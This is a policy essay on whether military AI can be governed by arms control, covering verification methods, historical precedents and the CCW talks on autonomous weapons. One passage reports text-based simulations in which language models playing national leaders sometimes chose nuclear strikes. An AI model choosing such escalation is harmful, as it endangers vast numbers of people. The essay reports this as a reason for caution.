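Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when distinguishability is low, and that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when integration is high. They applied the variables to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed position on them over time.

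| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: the "dead zone" |

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A program that finds tanks in aerial video may differ from one that finds lorries only in its training images, so an inspector would have to examine its inner workings to tell them apart. Armies and companies also use similar methods for many other purposes, and a government would fear that even a brief inspection could reveal some of those uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues,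 2025) likewise describes the gap between civilian and military AI as unusually small.

This is only a forecast, though. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that just improve other weapons, as much military AI does, so AI is not among their 24. Only five of the 24 are in the dead zone, and one of those, biotechnology, has a treaty, although nobody verifies compliance. A technology's classification can also change. Soviet missiles, for example, became much easier to tell from space rockets once the military put them in silos.

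AI is also too broad to have a single place in the table. Daley puts the large clusters of chips that train leading models somewhere between missiles and biotechnology. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply, but the same machines may serve commercial customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. The software inside a drone is even harder to check because it can't be seen from outside.

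### Neutrons and software

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep the longer-range SS-25. American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how the check worked. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured both missiles at Soviet bases to get a benchmark. Later teams took readings from outside each canister while their Soviet escorts watched. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever its reading. The neutron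 reading eased the conflict between openness and security because it gave inspectors the information they needed under the treaty and revealed little else about the missile.

Fujimoto and Benz, in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear checks work because they rest on physical measurements that experts can validate independently. AI has no equivalent measurements. Some researchers try to predict what a model will do by studying its internal workings, but their methods do not yet give proof that other experts would generally accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium, but an AI data centre contains no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted.

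The results of a nuclear inspection also stay accurate longer. Changing the number of warheads on a missile takes heavy and perhaps visible work, while an army can change the software in a thousand drones overnight. Even without an update, a system trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out. An inspector with complete access could therefore test a drone thoroughly and still be wrong about what it would do in a war.

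### What an inspector could learn from one drone

A drone might have one mode in which it sends an operator a picture of each target and waits for approval, and another in which it attacks anything that matches its target list. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, may switch between such modes depending on the mission.

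An inspector looking at a drone from outside would see a warhead, a camera, a computer and perhaps an antenna. Without an antenna or cable, no operator could approve an attack after launch, which is how investigators in Ukraine recognised the Russian drones found near Zaporizhzhia as autonomous. An antenna shows only that an operator could be involved, so inspecting the hardware cannot prove that a drone isn't autonomous.

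An inspector with access to a drone's software could find the step where the program waits for approval, then withhold approval on a test range and see whether the drone called off its attack. The inspector could also take a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprints from other drones. If an army had altered the software on 1% of a large fleet, a random check of 300 drones would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered drone.

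None of this would show which mode commanders would choose in a war, or whether operators would look carefully at the pictures before approving an attack. The fingerprint would also be useless after the next legitimate update unless inspectors approved every new version, and no army at war is likely to wait for its enemy to do that. In trying to prove that a human controls the weapon, the army would also have shown its rival what the drone looks for and so how to fool it.

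In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss whether a secure processor attached to the drone's AI chip could provide the proof instead. It might confirm that the drone needs human approval without revealing the rest of the software, or even block unapproved attacks. They call this "still quite speculative". Nobody has settled how to turn a promise about human control into a rule a chip can check. An army could also replace the chip when war began, and it is unclear how a rival could make sure this was impossible.

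Another weakness of a chip that only reports is that its owner can stop the reports at any moment. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could stop its own reports when the other did. That might work in peacetime, when an end to the reports would at least be a warning.

### Chip-based reporting

Most technical proposals concern the powerful chips in data centres. These chips would record how much computing they did, and perhaps where and for what, in a form their owner could not fake. A rival could then detect an undeclared training run above some agreed size. The rival would still miss work done on older or unregistered chips, and could not tell from a count of operations whether a model is for forecasting weather or planning air strikes.

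Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use. The ones a treaty would need most were the least developed. As of April 2026, there was no working prototype of a tamper-resistant meter on an AI chip. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to stop a government from falsifying the counts. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

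Checking a chip's location is closer to being practical. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks for less than $1 million over several years. The method could show that a chip had left its declared site, but not that an air force was using a chip at that site.

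Cryptographers can also prove, without revealing a model, that it produced a particular answer. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), one such proof took 803 seconds for a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof should be much faster for the small models that drones carry. But it would show only which model ran, so it would be little help in checking whether an operator approved an attack.

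A rival would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two hostile blocs could each build a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. Inspectors could also examine a random sample of new chips in detail. If a government had secretly altered 1,000 chips, testing one in every thousand new chips would give inspectors about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

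### Data-centre inspection

Inspectors in a data centre could count the chips and compare its electricity use with what the owner declared. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now because it needs no new technology. But no treaty on military AI gives a state the right to inspect a rival's data centres.

Proposals differ in how much access they would demand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty aimed at systems far more capable than people, would require continuous on-site checks of how chips are used. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests much milder trial inspections of only the largest clusters. Inspectors might examine a few racks at random to check for tampering with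 the remote monitoring.

Either scheme could expose a large secret training run at a site that inspectors knew about, but would be poor at finding out what the run was for. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operators were not trying to disguise it. Nobody has tested this systematically against operators who were. A weapons treaty would require inspectors to make much finer distinctions, such as whether a model was learning to recognise tanks or tractors, and there is no reason to expect power use to reveal that.

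Inspections would also reveal a lot about the inspected state. Daley considers an agreement by the United States and China to declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. The monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. They could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI, so the inspected state would have to guess what future software might find. Daley describes a vicious circle in which the inspected state shares less because it fears spying, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows.

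Daley would design the reports to answer the treaty's question and reveal as little else as possible, much as the neutron readings did. The inspected state could also check what information left the building. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that these methods could work against a hostile state.

Inspectors could also visit arms factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that these inspections could be ready in two to four years, although politics and secrecy might prevent them. Inspectors would look for especially powerful new weapons, such as new weapons of mass destruction. A setting in an ordinary drone's software would be much harder to find.

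### Logs of engagements

A weapon or its control system could record each attack, including what the sensors detected, who approved the strike and when. Such logs are the most direct evidence of human control because they show what the army did rather than what its equipment could do. They could show that nobody approved an attack, or that an operator approved a target every few seconds.

Fujimoto and Benz include logs among the things states might agree to share, along with code, training data and a model's parameters, but they do not design a system for sharing them. Such a system would have to deal with missing or falsified logs. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, along with any log it has not transmitted, and a drone that keeps radio silence transmits nothing. The army using these weapons also controls the logs and could delete or invent them.

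Forgery would be harder if the army had to give a neutral body a cryptographic fingerprint of every log on the day of the attack. If the other side later disputed a strike, the army would have to produce a log that matched the fingerprint. It could still file false logs from the start, or none for an attack it hoped to deny. Even accurate logs would reveal tactics and targets, so armies might agree to open them only long after a war, or only for a few disputed strikes. Access is a bigger obstacle than record-keeping. Even Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude, and a foreign enemy could hardly expect to see more than the supplier.

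### Challenge inspections

Under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a surprise inspection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar right to request inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a limit on computing. These inspections could reach places a state has not declared, which routine inspections do not cover.

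Surprise inspections are only a proposal for AI, and the chemical weapons precedent is not encouraging. By 2021, no state had used its right to request a surprise inspection for chemical weapons, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also have found the request too hostile to make.

Short-notice inspections would work less well for software than for missiles. Under the INF Treaty, the host had up to nine hours to bring a team to the inspection site. Hiding a missile and its launcher in that time is hard, but an army could replace a drone's software in minutes and restore it after the inspectors had left. A surprise visit could still find an undeclared data centre or a warehouse full of drones, because those take much longer to move.

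### National intelligence

States can also watch each other without permission, using satellites, spies, intercepted messages and captured equipment. Coe and Vaynman found that such monitoring was enough for some past agreements, when the weapons were large and slow to build. It also avoids much of the conflict between openness and security, because no state has to admit foreign inspectors.

Intelligence gathering is the only one of the five methods that states already use to check military AI. Satellites can detect big data centres by their heat, and procurement records show what an army has tried to buy. The best evidence so far about an autonomous weapon came from wrecked Russian drones, which Ukrainian experts had only because Russia was already using them. Intelligence would help much less with a weapon still in storage, or with one whose autonomous mode the army is saving for a war.

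A government that detects cheating may also be reluctant to say how it knows, because it can lose its source by publishing the evidence. But other countries may not believe the accusation if the evidence stays secret.

### Large training runs and small weapons

Many of these proposals would verify the training of very large models, because that requires thousands of chips in one place. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that chip-based checks should target the few developers at the frontier and leave smaller users alone. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing would escape their system, because they are mainly concerned with the most powerful models.

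Many weapons need far less computing power than a large AI training run. A top data-centre chip performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^20 in a week. That is more than 100,000 times below the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order, yet it should be ample for adapting a small image-recognition model to a drone. Even a perfectly enforced treaty on large training runs could therefore leave the software in most attack drones unrestricted.

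Fujimoto and Benz suggest that limits on computing power might work better for military AI than for AI in general, because a military system's danger might be more closely tied to the computing power it uses. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. It seems more likely to hold for systems that help commanders plan a campaign, which may use large models, than for drones.

A limit on the number of drones would be easier to check than a limit on their software. Aarne and Petrie mention that states could promise not to build huge drone fleets, which rivals could verify fairly well without special chips, although a country with many civilian drones might be able to convert them quickly. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states behave instead of what they possess. Under such a rule, an army could own a drone with an autonomous mode but could not use it in certain ways, such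 as in a city. Its enemy would not need to inspect the drone beforehand, but could respond to a violation only after the attack.

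## What the history of arms control shows about when shared rules hold

Rulers have tried to restrain new weapons for centuries, with mixed results. In 1097 and 1139, popes forbade using crossbows against Christians, but armies all over Europe had adopted them by the end of the twelfth century. In Japan, the Tokugawa government took control of gunsmiths in 1607 and then ordered so few guns that firearms almost vanished from Japanese warfare for 250 years.

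England tried something similar and gave up after 20 years. In 1523 Henry VIII restricted guns to people with an income of at least £100 a year, but when England went to war with France in 1543, he allowed them for any male aged 16 or over. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, attribute the difference mainly to Japan's lack of enemies. Nobody took advantage of Japan's restraint until 1853, when American warships arrived with guns that fired 64-pound shot. Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

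### What a comparison of past cases can show

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They rate 29 as at least partly successful, six as failures and three as short-lived. Three more collapsed after the Cold War, and nobody knows whether armies obeyed the three oldest rules. About 70% of the attempts with a known outcome worked to some extent, but that figure does not measure the chance that a treaty on military AI would work.

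The list includes only weapons that somebody tried to control, and states usually compete without trying to control the weapons involved. Some entries also overlap, with submarines and landmines each appearing twice and gas appearing in several. Scharre and Lamberth drew their explanation from the same history that it explains, so only later events can properly test it.

It is also hard to tell whether a treaty caused restraint or merely recorded it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons on the seabed or any weapons on the moon, and they kept both promises. But weapons in those places would have had little military value, so the superpowers might have held back without a treaty. They had no agreement on neutron bombs, which kill people but leave buildings standing, yet they avoided a race to build those too. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that whether a rule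 is legally binding makes little or no difference to its success. A treaty may still help states that already want restraint, because they need to know exactly what the others will refrain from doing.

### Why some rules hold

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of arms control depends on how much states want a rule and how practicable it is. In deciding whether they want a rule, states weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror. A weapon may seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, because it kills civilians along with soldiers, or because it makes a crisis more dangerous. The crossbow horrified the nobility because it let a peasant kill a knight. Whether a rule is practicable depends on how clear it is, whether armies can obey it in war, whether states can tell if others are obeying, and how many states must take part.

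Whether states will give up a weapon depends most on its military value. Most states have given up gas. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. The effect of people's horror at a weapon is less predictable. Armies have mostly avoided expanding bullets since a ban in 1899, but police forces use them because they stop an attacker and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander.

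In wartime, fear of retaliation does more than law to make states follow a rule. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Bashar al-Assad used it against Syrians who could not respond in kind. This kind of enforcement is harder with many participants. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) points out that an agreement is harder to maintain when many actors can get the technology and one state's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat.

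Some shared rules followed restraint by one country. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned them. In 1972 it also renounced changing the environment as a weapon, such as by altering the weather, and a treaty followed in 1977. These cases show that a unilateral limit need not prevent a shared one, but they don't prove that the American decisions produced the treaties. In both cases, the United States was also a superpower giving up something it could do without.

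### Who governs, and at what stage

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts forms of governance by who enforces them and the stage at which they apply. It focuses mainly on AI powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

| | Experts and companies | National governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | Professional limits on research | Limits on technology that states enforce | An agency that inspects and enforces |
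| **Spread** | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation, including export controls | One body that holds the technology for everyone |
| **Use** | Voluntary good practice | National standards | International regulation |

The best-known precedent for self-governance is the 1975 Asilomar conference. Biologists had paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed on safety measures that let the work resume. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this approach can succeed when experts agree on the aim and care more about their colleagues' disapproval than about what they could gain by ignoring it. It fails when the first state to develop a technology gains a large political advantage or the first firm makes a fortune, and advanced AI may offer both rewards.

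The article cites Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons as one example of professional pressure. Google dropped the pledge the year after the article appeared, and that reversal supports the article's general argument better than the pledge did.

Governments can punish firms that break national standards, so these standards are stronger than professional disapproval. But governments often exempt their own security services, and they have a reason to loosen the rules if a rival seems to be pulling ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect national standards to work better for the everyday use of AI than for military competition.

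They consider what they call "NPT+" the most feasible international option. It takes its name from the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. An NPT+ arrangement has three parts:

- A small club of states keeps the technology from spreading further.
- The club's members agree on limits to how they use it.
- Everyone else gets some of its economic benefits in return for going without.

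Great powers like nonproliferation agreements because these preserve their lead. Members also have less to fear from cheating, since the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first. The NPT has done very well by the standards of the 1960s, when forecasters expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades; there are now nine.

NPT+ combines the two responses to military AI, because its members share a rule that restricts everyone else. It therefore faces the same pressure from buyers and sellers as any export control. Members may also ignore violations by friendly states. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the strict Western system of export controls on communist countries.

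The club also does nothing to stop its members from competing with one another. Nuclear competition became less urgent once each superpower could survive a first strike and retaliate, because an extra warhead then added little. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not know whether AI will reach a similar point. If each improvement keeps bringing a military advantage, the club's members will be tempted to cut corners on safety.

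Like the existing chip controls, a club would have more hold over the largest models than over the small ones that run on drones.

### Have great powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that the apparent exceptions are not real ones.

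The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned weapons that might infect the attacker's own side, and the great powers already had nuclear weapons, which were a more reliable threat. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which seemed to have little military use, but left states free to develop other space weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences that did not work well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew when such defences began to look viable.

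This finding is a serious reason to doubt that the United States and China will give up their most useful military AI, but it is hard to disprove. Once a ban has succeeded, critics can nearly always say that the weapon was not very powerful or that it had substitutes. To test the claim fairly, researchers would have to judge the weapon's power and its substitutes by what governments believed before the ban.

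The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty may come closest to a counterexample. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited the size and total tonnage of their battleships, which were among the most powerful weapons of the time. They kept limits of this kind for 14 years, until Japan let them lapse. But the treaty capped an existing weapon instead of forbidding a new one, and for the first eight years it did not limit the number of cruisers and submarines. Whether the treaty is a counterexample depends on how well those ships could substitute for battleships.

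The United States, Russia and China all belong to the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which Emery-Xu and colleagues describe in their list of treaties as having an "intrusive verification regime". This is a counterexample to their broad claim that the great powers have been unwilling to accept invasive monitoring. The three countries accepted inspectors for a weapon they no longer valued highly, so intrusiveness alone may not be what makes great powers refuse monitoring.

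The nuclear record is also better than the finding suggests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looked at three types of nuclear treaty and found that the strongest widely used system of checks for each had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors did. This fits the finding because most nuclear treaties limited the number of weapons or kept other states from getting them, and did not require the great powers to do without them. The record includes only known failures, however, so it would miss a government that cheated successfully.

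### Blinding lasers and submarines

In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Many armies could have built such lasers, but none has fielded them. Armies gave up little under the ban because they could still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily. The ban was also easy to understand. The negotiators defined the weapon by its purpose, so engineers could not get around the rule by changing a technical detail such as the laser's power.

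The rules on submarines failed in both world wars. Under the law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and make sure its crew was safe. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for the crew of another ship. Britain made following these rules more dangerous by arming its merchant ships and telling them to fire on any submarine that was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent.

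At first, German submarines mostly obeyed the rules. In 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and began sinking merchant ships there without warning. After American protests it held back for long periods, but it abandoned all restraint in January 1917. Governments reaffirmed the rules in 1930 and 1936 without solving the practical problem. Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them on the day Britain declared war in 1939, and relaxed the order within weeks. In 1941 the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

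Any requirement that a person approve each attack by a drone may face the same problem as the submarine rules. The operator needs a link to the drone, and the enemy can jam a radio link or use it to find the operator. Having to stay in contact therefore removes some of the drone's advantage, somewhat as having to surface does for a submarine. Armies would be under the most pressure to drop such a rule when jamming was worst.

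However, the two cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most. Submarines were more valuable than blinding lasers, and the rules about them were more complicated and harder to obey. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has called the laser ban a poor precedent for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Gas and the bombing of cities

The Second World War offers a better-controlled comparison because the same governments feared both gas and the bombing of cities. They mostly kept gas off the battlefield but bombed each other's cities without restraint.

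Scharre and Lamberth do not give the 1925 treaty against gas most of the credit for keeping gas largely off the battlefield in the Second World War. All the major powers had large stocks of chemical weapons in 1939, and many had reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. They had also learned from the First World War that gas would not win a war. It had killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the dead. Using it again would have brought retaliation for little gain.

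Bombing cities did not win the Second World War quickly, and governments had tried to avoid it. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city was defended and so fell outside the rules. Poland could do little in return, but Hitler ordered his air force to attack only military targets in Britain, which could retaliate.

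On the night of 24 August 1940, German bombers lost their way and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. The rule had allowed bombing near cities but not bombing the cities themselves, so a navigational error was enough to break it. The rule against using gas was harder to break by accident because leaders could keep gas in central stores, and any use would have been an obvious decision to escalate.

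The contrast between gas and bombing is useful evidence that simple rules last longer, though gas may also have been less useful as a weapon. This evidence counts against rules that let an autonomous weapon attack in some places and not others. A drone that mistook a hospital for a barracks could start an escalation, and the other side would have no quick way to tell whether the attack was an error or an order.

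### Biological and chemical weapons

The two treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons both forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile them. But the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a second generation of biological weapons, a programme that continued into the 1990s. Scharre and Lamberth still rate the treaty as generally successful, with some exceptions. That seems generous, since one of the exceptions was a superpower. No country has used biological weapons on a large scale since 1972, but the danger these weapons pose to their users may explain this more than the treaty does.

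The Soviet programme also weakens the claim that nuclear weapons were a ready substitute for biological ones. The Soviet government had thousands of nuclear warheads and still thought biological weapons were worth a massive effort. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply, in effect, that other states signed without inspections because they did not consider cheating a critical threat. That could be true of the governments that signed in good faith, but Moscow evidently placed a higher value on the weapons.

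Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 can verify that a government destroys the stocks it declares, but they may not find stocks it hides. By 2022 they had verified the destruction of 99% of declared stocks, and the United States finished destroying the last of them in 2023. Syria, however, joined the convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

Comparing the chemical and biological weapons conventions suggests that inspections help, but doesn't prove it. By 1993 the Cold War was over and the great powers had less reason to keep chemical weapons. Stocks of nerve agent could also be weighed and burned. Software is much easier to copy and hide, so even with inspections, a treaty on military AI might turn out more like the biological convention than the chemical one.

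### Landmines on Russia's border

The landmine treaty shows what states can achieve without the main military powers. In 1980 the CCW restricted where armies could lay mines and required them to mark some minefields with fences or signs. Armies often ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries, and they had killed thousands of civilians and injured tens of thousands. When the CCW's members met in 1995, only 14 supported a ban, and the consensus rule let the others block it.

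A coalition of campaigners and sympathetic governments then left the CCW and negotiated its own treaty, which 122 countries signed in Ottawa in December 1997. The signatories promised never to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had destroyed or removed more than 53 million stockpiled mines since 1997.

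The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. It still seemed to influence the United States for a while. In 2014 the United States promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, but in 2024 it agreed to send them to Ukraine.

Many members joined when they felt safe. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes that Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia joined in 2004 and Latvia in 2005. Finland ratified it in 2012 and Poland soon afterwards. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made these countries reconsider.

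Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the three Baltic states gave formal notice on 27 June 2025 that they were withdrawing from the treaty. Finland followed on 10 July, citing its defence needs in a worse security environment, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. The last of the five, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

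Finland is moving quickly to use its new freedom. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that it wants to restart landmine production at home. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, reports that the mines are expected to cost €100 million, with contracts by late 2027 and production from 2028.

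*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a report from Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), examines why Finland changed its mind about mines. It finds several reasons, including political shifts in Finland and the United States, but the most important was a new view of Russian strategy and tactics after the war in Ukraine. Finland now thought mines were more useful, although their horror and the text of the treaty had not changed. Finland's change of mind is a fairly good test of Scharre and Lamberth's explanation because it happened after they had published it. They had also pointed out that countries near Russia might come to feel differently about mines.

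Ukraine's case is worse for the treaty because Ukraine is a member at war. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) reports that Ukraine used anti-personnel mines in 2022. Under the treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine has declared its membership "suspended". Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

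Still, five departures from a treaty with more than 160 members do not amount to a collapse. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot have caused the rise, because none took effect before the last days of the year.

The Mine Ban Treaty could save lives without Russia or the United States because every field that an army leaves unmined is safer for the people who live there, whatever happens elsewhere. An agreement on autonomous weapons among willing states might do some good in the same way, but the members most likely to need the weapons would be the most likely to leave.

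### New START and treaties between two rivals

Agreements between two countries should be the easiest to make and police, and the United States and the Soviet Union made a series of them. New START, which took effect between the United States and Russia in 2011, was the latest to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. It set clear numerical limits, provided for inspections, and covered weapons that both sides already had in abundance. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes.

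The treaty therefore did well on most of Scharre and Lamberth's factors and still ended. Clear lines and few parties help rivals who want a deal, but they can't keep a government in a deal it no longer wants. Expiry is a less serious failure than cheating, though. The limits applied for years and gave each side a better idea of what the other had.

Other countries can also undo a treaty between two rivals. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it worried about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia complained that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not bind China, and American strategists worried about Chinese missiles too, although the United States withdrew in 2019 because of Russian cheating. If the United States and China signed a treaty on military AI, either could cite the drones made by Russia, Israel, Turkey and many other countries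 as a reason to leave.

### Three uses of military AI

Scharre and Lamberth think that a ban on all military AI is probably impossible. "No AI" would be as vague as a promise by nineteenth-century armies to use no industrial technology. They expect more from narrow rules, so the scores below apply the factors to particular uses. The scores are judgements from the evidence so far. For autonomous weapons and nuclear command, they concern a rule that a person must decide on each attack or launch. For decision support, they concern a rule limiting software that recommends targets or plans.

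| | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value of what the rule forbids** | High, especially under jamming | Low for most nuclear states | High |
| **Perceived horror** | Considerable | Extreme | Slight |
| **Clarity of the line** | Poor | Good for launch decisions, poor for advice | Very poor |
| **Ability to obey in war** | Poor | Good | Mixed |
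| **Ability to check** | Poor | Very poor | Very poor |
| **States needed** | Many | Nine | Many |
| **Substitute** | Remotely controlled weapons | Human judgement | Slower staff work |

The prospects for a general ban on autonomous weapons are poor. Russia already appears to use them, so a ban would no longer be pre-emptive, as the ban on blinding lasers was. Remotely controlled drones are a good substitute only when their link to the operator works. Some armies guide drones through a fibre-optic cable that the enemy can't jam, but the cable limits the drones' range.

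Scharre and Lamberth suggest basing rules on what rivals can see. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, because inspectors could recognise a missile more easily than its warhead. The laser ban was clear, and states gave up little by obeying it. A ban on small armed drones would also be clear, but it would take away one of the most useful weapons of the war in Ukraine. A rule about human control would require less sacrifice but is unclear.

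A rule that only a person may order a nuclear launch has better prospects. It is simple, it concerns only nine states, and their leaders already keep tight control of nuclear weapons. Most of those leaders would gain little from letting a machine decide. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which language models played national leaders and sometimes chose nuclear strikes. These were text-based games, not tests of real command systems, but they give governments another reason for caution.

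Scharre and Lamberth point out that rivals could not see whether a state was complying. That might matter less here than for most weapons, because a state that learned of a rival's cheating would have little reason to copy it. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack could be an exception, since it might want a machine that retaliated automatically. The biological convention also shows that a state may secretly want something that others think useless.

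The rule would be much less clear when applied to software that advises leaders. The Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a wider network that uses AI to sort information from many sources. A president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept a computer's warning of an attack, and the launch would still comply with the rule. As with the seabed, it would be hard to know whether an agreement had changed anything, because leaders already want to keep the decision for themselves.

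A treaty limiting decision-support software has the worst prospects of the three. Armies use this software for supply, maintenance and planning as well as targeting, and one program can do several of these jobs at once. Nobody outside a headquarters can see which recommendations an officer followed or how long the officer thought about them, so neither side could detect violations and enforce the treaty by retaliating.

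However, an army can reduce this kind of harm without its rivals' agreement. National law and military orders can already require it to give officers more time to check each target, or to stop using a program that makes too many mistakes. These precautions may slow the army somewhat, and its commanders may abandon them in a hard-fought war.

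## The record of negotiations on military AI from 2014 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the convention's 128 parties agreed to continue these discussions until 2028. Most of them wanted to negotiate a treaty, but the parties did not agree to do so.

Drafts and votes are better evidence of what governments want than speeches, because a delegation can praise human control in public and then delete it from a draft. Votes are less reliable evidence when a resolution is non-binding, because a government risks little by supporting it.

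### How the mandate changed

The parties give their experts a mandate, which sets the scope and length of their work. In 2013 the mandate was only to "discuss the questions" these weapons raise. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can take part in the group, which works by consensus like the rest of the convention.

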